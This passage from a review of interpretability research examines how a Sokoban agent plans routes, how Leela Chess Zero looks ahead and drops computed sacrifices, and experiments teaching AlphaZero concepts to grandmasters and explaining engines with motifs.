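The network then converts the chosen route into a move for the agent. It copies the box's down arrow into an agent channel, one square higher, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. The agent channels extend a path from the agent to that square by the same method. A final set of channels selects the arrow at the agent's current position, and the output layers turn it into a move.

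The network uses another mechanism to abandon dead ends. In a larger level, a route growing backward from the target went straight past a junction, met a wall, turned, and met another wall. Negative activity at the last wall then spread back along the route through the same extension kernels, weakening it as far as the junction. The other branch grew instead and reached the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the activity at the last wall positive, the network tried to extend the route through the wall.

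They repeated the test on 512 levels, when a route was about to fade next to a square with negative activity. Making that square positive stopped the route from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They point out that negative activity in short-term channels also comes from the winner-takes-all mechanism, so some of those routes would have faded for a different reason.

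Their account also predicts that the agent should struggle with long routes on boards larger than the 10×10 training grid (outer walls included), because the kernels are only strong enough for routes of ordinary length. On large boards, the activity died out after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2, without further training. The agent then solved a zigzag level on boards up to 25×25, where it had previously failed above 15×15. They report that it also solved a 40×40 level. The main text gives the factor for this as 1.4, while the appendix gives 1.2 and says 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop. With either factor, they repaired a failure by changing the weights that their explanation identified, a test that few explanations of neural networks have passed.

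### When the mechanism appears in training

Taufeeque and colleagues also measured the winner-takes-all weights in checkpoints from the two billion training steps. They averaged the weights connecting each direction's channels to themselves, which should become positive, and the weights connecting different directions, which should become negative.

| Training steps | Winner-takes-all weights |
|---|---|
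| 0 to 10 million | Both averages stay near zero |
| 10 to 19 million | The first becomes positive and the second negative |
| 19 million | The combined measure reaches its maximum of +1 |
| 19 million to 2,000 million | The pattern stays, and the averages grow to about 0.5 and −0.2 |

By this account, the structure is in place after less than 1% of training. The combined measure is

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|),

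where *self* and *cross* are the two averages. It went from −1 to +1, which looks like a sharp phase transition. But the formula gives +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, whatever their size. Weights of 0.001 and −0.001 score +1, and so do the final weights of 0.5 and −0.2. The jump therefore marks the point at which two small averages had both changed sign. The mechanism may have become strong enough to choose between routes later.

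The change is also less abrupt relative to how long the agent had trained by then. Nine million steps is less than half a percent of the whole run, but the agent had trained for only ten million steps before that.

Taufeeque and colleagues say that the plan-extension kernels and the winner-takes-all weights emerged in distinct phases, but in describing the stages they give figures only for the winner-takes-all weights. Extra time began to help the agent within 70 million steps, which is consistent with the weights forming first and the benefit following. Because 70 million is an upper limit, the delay could have been short. Bush and colleagues' agent fits the same general picture, but it came from a different training run with a different form of input, so its checkpoints cannot establish the order of events in the first agent.

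The timeline tracks weights and does not show how the agent played before they formed. Planning may have replaced earlier habits, as seeking the cheese replaced heading for the corner in many mazes, or it may have extended them.

Networks trained from different random seeds develop similar planning mechanisms. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks and labelled their channels automatically, by how well each predicted future moves. With this method, they found 21 to 31 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels in each of the five networks. Every network had forward and backward extension kernels, and most had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. The automatic labels are rougher than the manual ones, with an F1 score of 73.7% against them on the first network.

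### Planning or elaborate rules of thumb

Someone could accept all of these measurements and still doubt that the agent plans. Each kernel is a simple local rule, such as "if a box will move right from here, it will probably move right from the next square". On this view, the agent applies many rules of thumb at once, and the result looks like a plan only because of the researchers' arrows.

But a search program also consists of simple rules, so what matters is what the rules compute together. Taufeeque and colleagues list four parts that a search needs: a way to represent states, a model of what each action leads to, a rule for what to explore next, and a way to choose among the results. The path channels and extension kernels provide versions of the first two. The preference for straight routes influences what the network explores, and a winner-takes-all mechanism chooses among the results.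 The extension kernels encode where a push moves a box, so the network has learned part of a model of its environment even though its training was model-free.

The agent also forms routes in situations where it could hardly have learned ready-made responses. Bush and colleagues showed it levels with five or six boxes and levels without the agent in them, and the decoded arrows still joined boxes to targets. When they added a wall across a planned route during play, the route changed. The agent adapted less reliably when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and it kept to the old route in two of their five examples.

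The evidence for the second condition, evaluation, is harder to assess. The network discards routes that run into walls, which is a kind of evaluation, but it does not seem to compare the rewards that complete routes would bring. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short, it chose the shorter one. Although the training reward penalized every move, the agent usually takes short routes because the network finishes building them sooner.

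The Sokoban agent therefore plans by Bush and colleagues' definition, though its form of evaluation is narrow. The evidence does not fully establish planning under a definition that requires an agent to weigh the value of different outcomes, as AlphaZero's search does.

Taufeeque and colleagues present the agent as an example of a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They interpret the activity in the path channels as a learned value function. This activity does not account for route length, which they consider a harmless difference from the training reward. But they acknowledge that the activity does not behave like an estimate of future reward, and that the choice between routes has built-in biases. The evidence that the network represents and selects routes is much stronger than the evidence that it represents how good they are.

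Another objection is that the network's design suits Sokoban. The DRC has a memory cell for every square of the board, and each cell exchanges information with its neighbours, just as each square in Sokoban affects the squares beside it. This gives the network something close to a map on which to represent routes, although Guez and colleagues regarded the design as a weak and general assumption. Bush and colleagues agree that it is especially suited to grid worlds. Sokoban also suits a search from both ends, because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

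Bush and colleagues also tested variations on the original design. A version with nine layers and one tick per move solved 94.2% of new levels, and extra time let it solve another 5.3% of medium levels. A version with one layer and nine ticks solved 84.9% of new levels, and extra time added only 0.8% on medium levels. They also trained a 24-block network with no memory, which has to do all its computation for a move in a single pass. Its box arrows became clearer up to about the tenth block and its agent arrows up to about the sixteenth, as if it planned where to push the boxes before planning its own path. It had a workable plan by the tenth block in two of the four levels they illustrate.

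All of these networks process the board as a grid. Bush and colleagues tried only one other game, a small version of Pac-Man, which is also played on a grid. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Chess is a different problem because a queen can cross the board in one move and an opponent replies, so look-ahead in a chess network has to be shown separately.

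A person can say where the Sokoban agent plans to push a box, what will make it abandon that route, and which weights to change if the route is too long for it. A fast policy can therefore contain a procedure that people can describe, even though this agent gives no reasons for its moves and training never rewarded it for being understandable. Taufeeque and colleagues still cannot explain how the agent decides to leave one box half-way and work on another, or why slightly reshaping an obstacle or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses.

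## What a trained chess network computes before it moves

To study whether chess networks look ahead, researchers have focused on a version of Leela Chess Zero that they run without its search. They can show that it uses information about later moves, but they cannot describe its method step by step, although others have done so for the Sokoban agent. They have also found thousands of positions where the network seems to compute a winning line and then plays a different move.

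### Leela's network

Leela's network is a *transformer*, the design behind most language models. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model keeps a list for each token of its text. It has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues give its size as 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues put the same model at about 95 million.

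In each layer, the squares first exchange information through 24 attention heads. Each head computes a 64×64 table of weights that set how much one square receives from another. The layer then processes each square's numbers separately. Both steps add their results to the numbers already stored for each square.

The last stage scores each move using only the final numbers for two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Suppose moving a knight to g6 is good because a rook can then give checkmate on h4. Any information the network stores on h4 has to reach g6 or the knight's starting square before it can raise the knight move's score. Researchers can therefore search for look-ahead by tracing the information that passes between squares.

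Leela's developers trained this version by supervised learning on searches guided by an earlier Leela network. This is the imitation half of expert iteration. The network normally receives the current position and the seven before it. Jenner and colleagues briefly retrained it to play equally well without the earlier positions, so they could edit a position without inventing a history for it.

### Finding positions that call for look-ahead

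A strong player can choose many chess moves without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where rules of thumb were likely to fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. The first move in the line is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move.

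The researchers discarded a puzzle if a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's moves in the line a probability above 10%. They also discarded it if the large network gave any of those moves less than 50%, because a network that misses the solution may not represent it. They kept only puzzles where the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

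The selection favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move in 47% of the original puzzles and 83% of the remaining ones, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved. The effects Jenner and colleagues measured were generally weaker in the other 17% of the remaining puzzles.

### Testing which squares matter

*Activation patching* is a causal intervention that shows which stored information a network needs. The researchers run the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered copy of it. They then rerun the network on the original puzzle, but replace the numbers for one square at one layer with those from the altered copy. If the right move becomes much less probable, the replaced numbers contained information the network needed.

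The altered copy differs from the puzzle by one added pawn, one removed pawn or one relocated piece. A program tried a few hundred such changes for each puzzle and kept those that cut the large network's probability for the right move to below 10% but hardly affected the small network's. Of these, it chose the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least. The comparison therefore targets features of the position that the large network uses and the small one does not.

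Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

One of the puzzles is the knight sacrifice on g6 described above. A pawn captures the knight, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. Patching had the greatest effect at the altered square in early layers, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in late layers. The averages over all the puzzles follow the same pattern, as if information about the later move reached the square of the first move just in time to affect its score.

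### Blocking the information

One attention head seems to carry much of this information. Head 12 of layer 12 often moves more information from the third move's square to the first move's square than between any other pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues set the entry for this pair, one of about 1.5 million attention entries in the network, to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero had much less effect. The reverse was true in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, so this head may specialise in sacrifices that the opponent accepts.

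Other heads connect squares according to the way a piece moves. Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues found 22 that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If a rook makes the third move, the rook heads could show what it would attack from its new square. Using only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers tested this by stopping these heads from passing information from that square to any square except the one the rook would come from. This lowered the log odds of the right first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces or choosing a random square made little difference.

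A probe trained to predict where the third move lands, given the square of the first move, was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The score can be this high because the network solves all of the puzzles and the opponent's replies in them are nearly forced. In ordinary positions the third move depends much more on what the opponent chooses.

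A large stock of learned patterns might explain some of these results. The network could have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when a rook can reach the h-file, in which case h4 would matter without any calculation. The experiment with the rook heads counts against the simplest version of this idea, because the network must represent what the piece would do from a square it has not reached. Cruz concedes that nobody can say for certain whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. It does look ahead in the sense used here, since it represents a later move and uses it to choose the next one, but how it finds that later move is unknown.

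### Longer lines and competing lines

Cruz extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. The results depended heavily on which squares the moves in a puzzle landed on.

| The opponent's reply and the player's next move | Effect of patching the square of that next move |
|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
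| The reply and the next move land on new squares | Moderate |
| The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | Weak |

The order was the same for the third and fifth moves and held partly for the seventh. Cruz concludes that the network uses similar mechanisms at different distances rather than a separate one for each. In some puzzles, head 12 of layer 12 also carries information from the squares of the fifth and seventh moves, which supports this conclusion. Head 12 matters most in lines that end in checkmate, and head 17 in the same layer is more active in other lines.

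The network's look-ahead appears to reach its limit at about the seventh move. Patching that move's square had a small effect, and a probe on the trained network predicted the move only slightly better than a probe on an untrained one.

The opponent's replies are harder to interpret. Probes could decode them from the activations, but patching the activations at the square where a reply lands had no strong direct effect unless one of the player's moves also landed there. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation.

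Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line. The test required puzzles in which the network gave two different first moves a probability of at least 30% each and was confident about how both lines would continue. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions, and the published results come from groups of 36 to 111 puzzles. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more probable.

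The network therefore holds information about two futures at once, but this result does not show that it compares them. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that lowers one move's score raises the others' probabilities. If two moves have equal scores and the rest have negligible probability, lowering only the second move's score by 1 raises the first move's probability from 50% to 73%. Cruz found that head 12 of layer 12 carries information separately within each line, which fits two independent assessments at least as well as a comparison.

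### Reading a move from every layer

Each layer adds to the numbers stored for a square, so researchers can stop after any layer and use the network's final stage to choose a move from the numbers at that point. This technique is called the *logit lens*, after the raw scores, or logits, that a network turns into probabilities. Leela's network also rescales its numbers after each addition, so Sandmann and colleagues kept the later layers' rescaling but replaced their additions with zeros.

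The researchers treated the moves read at each point as a separate chess player. These 16 players met in a tournament with 200 openings for each pairing, and each always played its most probable move. Another Leela policy network with a known rating set the rating scale.

| Where the move is read | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| After layer 0 | 609 |
| After layer 5 | 993 |
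| After layer 10 | 1,082 |
| After layer 11 | 1,117 |
| After layer 12 | 1,356 |
| After layer 13 | 1,670 |
| After layer 14 (the full network) | 2,268 |

The rating rises quickly up to layer 5, gains only 124 points over the next six layers, and then gains 1,151 over the last three. Until about layer 12, the ranking of moves has almost nothing to do with the final ranking, while the spread of the probabilities stays roughly constant. The network thus keeps reordering the moves rather than picking one early and concentrating probability on it.

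The knight sacrifice on g6 is a typical case. After layer 0, the most probable move is a queen check, at 40.0%. A rook move that attacks Black's queen is the most probable from layer 3 or 4 to layer 8, peaking at 69.4%. The sacrifice first becomes the most probable move at layer 9, with only 14.7%, and ends at 70.7%.

The rating may rise slowly through the middle layers partly because of the method. The final stage was trained on the output of layer 14, so it can give misleading results when applied to earlier layers. It also scores a move only from the squares where the move starts and ends. Patching shows that around layers 10 and 11, information about the third move is still on that move's own square, where it cannot yet affect the score of the first move. In layer 12, where the rating starts to climb steeply, head 12 moves some of this information to where it can affect that score. The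 middle layers may therefore do a lot of useful computation that the logit lens does not detect.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues noticed that an intermediate layer often had the right move but the network's final output did not. They call these positions *forgotten puzzles*. Using the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the right first move, so that it could complete the line.

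In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, the player has to give up material, and in 76.9% the right first move is a check. In 68.3% of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead. About 45.6% of the solutions end in checkmate, and roughly half of those need only two moves by the player.

An intermediate layer might find the right move by luck, or because early layers generally favour checks and captures, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, cutting the single entry in head 12 changed the log odds more than cutting the other 4,095 entries together.

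The next test used the forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the entry made that move lose first place in 29.9% of them, so the computed line sometimes determines which move the network prefers at this intermediate stage. In the other 70%, the move stayed first without the entry, perhaps because other heads carry the same information or because the move also looks good for simpler reasons.

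### A rook sacrifice that the network drops

In one forgotten puzzle, White's rook on g3 stands between the two queens. White wins by capturing on g7 with the rook, which gives check and clears the diagonal. Black has to capture the rook, and White then takes the queen on h4.

| Probability after | Rook takes g7 | Queen takes a7 | King to f1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 53.0% | 27.2% | 0.1% |
| Layer 5 | 63.7% | 33.1% | 0.3% |
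| Layer 10 | 82.7% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| Layer 12 | 80.7% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Layer 13 | 50.8% | 2.2% | 30.4% |
| Layer 14 | 31.6% | 0.3% | 53.0% |

The two leading moves after layer 0 are both captures. One layer is hardly enough to work out that the rook capture wins a queen, so its early lead probably comes from a general preference for captures. By layer 10 the network rates the good capture higher and the bad one lower than before, which looks more like calculation. The quiet king move is negligible until layer 11 and overtakes the sacrifice only in the last layer.

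Stockfish rates the king move as 2.5 pawns in Black's favour and the rook capture as more than 6 pawns in White's. The network's value output also favours the rook capture, giving White a 99.5% chance of winning after it and 0.9% after the king move. Before either move, it gives White only 20.0%, so the value output also fails to reflect the strength of the sacrifice until it is played.

The same contradiction appears in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, where the network's value estimate is better after the right move than after the one it chooses. A fast policy picks a move without evaluating the positions that would follow. Evaluating the position after every legal move, the other way to use such a network without a full search, would often avoid these mistakes.

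### The shift towards safe play

To find out what replaces the sacrifices, Sandmann and colleagues measured which moves each layer favours in terms of Stockfish's older, hand-written scores. For every legal move, they calculated how much it changes a score such as the safety of the player's own king. They then averaged the changes, weighting each by the probability that the layer gives the move:

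Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)]

Here π(m) is the layer's probability for move m, and c is the score. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 30 points, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = +5.

Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. By the end, the two attacking scores and the two defensive ones have similar averages.

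Such a shift would explain the dropped sacrifices, but the two could also occur together without one causing the other. The researchers therefore tried *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the activations. They used ordinary positions instead of puzzles to calculate how the activations after a given layer must change to strengthen a preference, then changed them in the opposite direction.

Weakening the preference for reducing the opponent's threats worked best. The push was applied after layer 13 and was about half as large as the average activations there. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved. On the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the same push recovered 71.7%. Random pushes of the same kind had far less effect.

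Sandmann and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that learned preferences for safety override the computed solutions. There is good evidence that weakening such a preference changes the outcome, but it is less clear that the push works only by restoring solutions the network had already computed. Puzzles reward aggression, so a network more inclined to sacrifice pieces would solve more of them whatever had caused its earlier failures. In the general set, the network given the push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to restore.

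The override occurs mostly at the end of the last layer. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move is still ahead after that layer's attention step and loses its lead only during the final processing of each square. Nobody has worked out how this final processing computes the change. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but tested the cause in only one.

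### Why the training target is not to blame

Leela's network learned to imitate a search, but that search would rarely have preferred the quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search, with its original settings, on the forgotten puzzles. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the move probabilities read after layer 13 were closer to the search's distribution of visits than the network's final probabilities were. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have been corrected towards the sacrifice.

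Such tactical positions most likely never came up in training. Training reduces the average error over the positions in its data, using the same weights for all of them. Suppose a late adjustment towards safe moves lowers the error by 0.02 in each of 99 ordinary positions and raises it by 1 in one tactical position. The total error falls by 0.98, so training would strengthen the adjustment even if the data included the tactical position. Without that position, the adjustment would raise the error in none of the positions being trained on.

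The last layer does far more good than harm by this measure, since the network's rating is about 600 points lower without it. The published figures for the steering experiment also imply that only about 450 of the 10,000 general puzzles are forgotten, or around 40% of the puzzles the network fails.

In the full engine, search makes up for most of this loss. With enough simulations the engine finds the move, but it needs more than it would if it used the probabilities read after layer 13. Sandmann and colleagues suspect that language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason have less protection, because they learn only from the attempts they sample, as in policy-gradient training for games. They argue for this but did not test it on language models.

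Sandmann and colleagues infer that finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead would expect the rook sacrifice. A wrong move also does not show that the network lacked the means to find the right one. An explanation of a fast policy would have to cover both what each part computes and how the parts compete to determine the final choice.

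### Layer order is not training order

From the first layer to the last, the moves look like those of a player improving from beginner to master, with captures and checks at first and deep sacrifices near the end. Training adjusts all 15 layers together, so this sequence is not a replay of training. Layer 3 of the finished network has been fully trained, and its output suits the layers above it. Early in training, the full network would have played differently, with weak computation in every layer. Litman showed that the depth at which a network does its work can vary without any training, by changing only the network's skill setting.

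The finished network would look the same whether look-ahead or the preference for safety developed first, but the order matters for whether later policies replace earlier ones or build on them. If the preference came first, the forgotten puzzles may be cases where it persisted after the network learned to look ahead. If look-ahead came first, training later added the preference as a correction that is right on average but wrong on these puzzles.

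Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all studied finished networks, so their work does not show when look-ahead emerges during training. The comparison of several Leela networks cannot show this either, because they are separate models of different sizes, not stages of one training run. Hammersborg and Strümke followed a Leela network through 12 checkpoints, but they probed for concepts such as being in check, not for future moves. For the Sokoban agent, researchers traced the start of one planning mechanism to the first 1% of training.

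A similar timeline for chess would need checkpoints from a single training run of a Leela transformer. Researchers could patch the square of the third move at each checkpoint and record when this first has a larger effect than patching other squares. They would have to choose the puzzles carefully, because the original set includes only puzzles that the finished network solves, and an early checkpoint would fail most of them. They would also have to search all the heads at each checkpoint, because head 12 of layer 12 may have had a different function, or none, earlier in training.

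## Experiments on explaining learned policies to people

Researchers who study a network's internals usually judge an explanation by whether it predicts what the network will do. They can also give the explanation to a person or a second network and check whether that learner chooses better moves. This test works even for concepts that no one has named, whereas the probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* could find only concepts that someone had already defined.

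### From two lines of play to a concept

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues ran the most complete experiment of this kind, published as a preprint in 2023, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, and as a journal paper in 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They wanted to find chess ideas that AlphaZero had learned but people didn't know, and to teach them to grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that another player can use, and represent it as a vector v with one number for each activation in a layer.

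To find difficult positions, they took two late versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points and kept positions from its games where the two favoured different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Let zₜ⁺ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ those after t moves of a rejected line. The concept vector is the solution of

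minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in v and T is the length of the line. As with the penalty on the AlphaZero probes, minimising this sum sets most of the values to zero. The inequalities require the concept to be at least as strong along the preferred line as along the rejected one, at every step. If the preferred plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequalities are reversed.

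An invented layer with three activations shows how this works. A vector of zeros would satisfy every inequality as written, so this example requires each difference to be at least 1. The activations are (2, 1, 0) and then (3, 1, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 1, 0) and then (1, 2, 1) along the rejected one. The smallest vector that works is (1, 0, 0), which gives differences of 1 and 2, so the concept is whatever the first activation responds to.

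Two lines of play differ in many accidental ways, so the team added rejected lines that branch off later, which reduced the number of vectors that fit. They also ignored pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally, since the choice may be arbitrary. Even so, most of the vectors were useless or described ideas people already have, so the team used two filters to remove them.

### An earlier checkpoint as the pupil

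The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected other positions where the same inequalities hold, called *prototypes*, and randomly split them into training and test positions. They then selected an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that could play chess but had not yet learned the concept, choosing the latest one whose top move matched the final network's in fewer than 20% of the positions. They trained this checkpoint to imitate the final network's move probabilities on the training positions, then counted how often the two networks' moves matched on the test positions.

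Because a weak player may improve by copying a strong one on any positions, the team also taught other pupils with random positions from AlphaZero's games. These pupils improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a pupil reached a level on the concept that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training (the preprint gives the upper figure as 100,000). This teaching test filtered out 97.6% of the concepts.

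The filter is harder to interpret because pupils taught with prototypes did better even on random positions than pupils taught with random positions. A lesson about one specific idea should help mainly where that idea applies. The prototypes may be more instructive in general, for example because the right move in them is harder to find. Teaching a third group with equally difficult positions that share no concept could test this.

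### Testing whether a concept is new to people

The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both through the network and recorded the activations. In layer 19, the activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. They took this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain something the human games lack, and searched for concepts in that layer and in layer 23, which showed a similar difference.

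They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions of each set. The *novelty score* is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's. For example, if the errors are 0.40 and 0.31, the score is 0.09. They kept a concept only if the score was positive however many directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter.

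The comparison somewhat favours AlphaZero, because the concept vectors came from its games. It also measures what people play rather than what they know. A grandmaster may understand a plan but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent in a timed game.

### Four grandmasters

The team then taught the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held a world championship title. Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and in the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, apparently counting repeats.

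| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

A puzzle counts as solved if the player chooses AlphaZero's move. (The published table gives the last change as 6%, which would be right for 7 of 16.) The second phase had no score, but the players commented that some ideas were "clever" and others "not natural", and that the positions were hard to understand.

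In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a move most players would consider obvious. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black's h-pawn to advance to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The small weakness on h6 makes a later queen sacrifice work, and without it White would be lost. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on the concept before instruction and two of four afterwards.

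Together the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. That is a large gain, but the sample is too small to estimate it precisely. All four players improved, which would happen one time in 16 if instruction had no effect and each player was equally likely to get better or worse. Counting by concept gives more data. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But if one treats the concepts as independent, eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is still more than chance would usually produce, but by a much smaller margin than the paper implies.

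The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the number of players. After a dozen puzzles with quiet, surprising solutions, a grandmaster might start looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but argue that top players look for them anyway. The third set of puzzles might also have been easier, since randomly dividing so few puzzles can produce uneven sets. Unlike the checkpoint pupils, the grandmasters had no comparison group that learned from random positions. The study therefore shows that top players can get closer to AlphaZero's choices after seeing its lines, but not that the concepts caused the improvement. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

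The players also received no verbal explanation of the concepts. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop move as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but acknowledge that this description may be incomplete.

### Motifs written as short programs

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, put their explanations into words. Their method, BinProp, explains why an engine prefers one move to another by finding features, or *motifs*, that tend to be present after the preferred move and absent after the other. Each motif, such as "the player to move is ahead in material", is a short Python function that returns True or False for a position.

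BinProp first builds a library of motifs. A language model proposes one, and a program tests it on 100,000 positions that Stockfish rates as clearly better for the player to move and 100,000 that it rates as clearly worse. The material motif is true in 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. The program keeps a motif if the gap is above one percentage point and the motif doesn't mostly repeat one already in the library. The language model is given the result and proposes another motif, and this repeats 100 times. To explain a particular move, BinProp then picks the motifs that best combine a large gap with a good fit to a few sample continuations.

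Press and Golubev test their method on continuations it has not seen. For each of 100 test positions, the test set has eight boards where the player kept the advantage, eight that followed the weaker move, and eight "nearby negatives", where the player started with the right move but went wrong later. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. A motif such as "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the first two groups but fail on the third, because the pawn is there in both good and bad versions of the same line.

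When Press and Golubev simply asked language models for explanations, the models often named details of this kind. BinProp raised the average score of each of the eight models they tested. Anthropic's Fable 5 gained the most, rising from 0.031 to 0.296.

A rule that gave random answers, true half the time, would average about 0.35 on this score, because each accuracy averages 0.5 and the score is the lowest of three. No model reached that with BinProp. Real chess features do worse than random answers because they often have the same value on every board from one game, which makes the score zero. The averages therefore don't measure how often an explanation is right, and part of the improvement could come from motifs that vary more from board to board.

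In another, more reassuring test, Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs and had them choose between a continuation of Stockfish's best move and a continuation of a worse move. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets chose the continuation of the best move more often (the correlation was 0.66), so the score tracks something about chess.

They also asked 15 titled players, most of them FIDE Masters (two ranks below grandmaster), to compare explanations. Each player saw two positions and two explanations of why one position was better, one from BinProp and one from direct prompting, and chose the better explanation.

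| Questions | Responses | Preferred BinProp | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 59.9% | 48.5–70.9% |
| At least 75% agreement | 133 | 66.9% | 49.6–82.8% |
| Unanimous | 71 | 74.6% | 48.4–94.7% |

All three intervals include 50%, so the players may have had no real preference. When two players judged the same question, they agreed 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The study also measured only which text the players preferred, not whether the text helped them find a move, so it tests less than the study with grandmasters.

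Press and Golubev applied the discovery method to Go with one change, using the engine KataGo to rate positions. The score rose for all eight models, with the best going from 0.159 to 0.314. Some of the motifs estimate territory from nearby stones, and others compare how many stones each side has in danger of capture. Press and Golubev report that the method also finds useful concepts in draughts and shogi. The study with players covered only chess.

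BinProp explains an engine's choices, not how the engine computes them. It uses the engine's lines and ratings but never its activations, so it would give the same explanation for any other engine with the same lines and ratings. Press and Golubev state that their score does not test whether motifs "reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". Stockfish also differs greatly from a fast policy because it searches millions of positions per second.

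### Chess tactics as logic rules

Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, had earlier tried logic rules as explanations. Each rule describes a pattern and suggests a move when a position matches it. The fork rule, for example, suggests a move that lets one piece attack the king and another piece at once. Krishnan and Martens converted seven patterns that PAL, a 1992 program, had learned from labelled examples into such rules. The rules did not come from a neural network and do not explain any particular network's computation or choices. Krishnan and Martens hoped that rules like these could eventually describe the strategies of strong agents.

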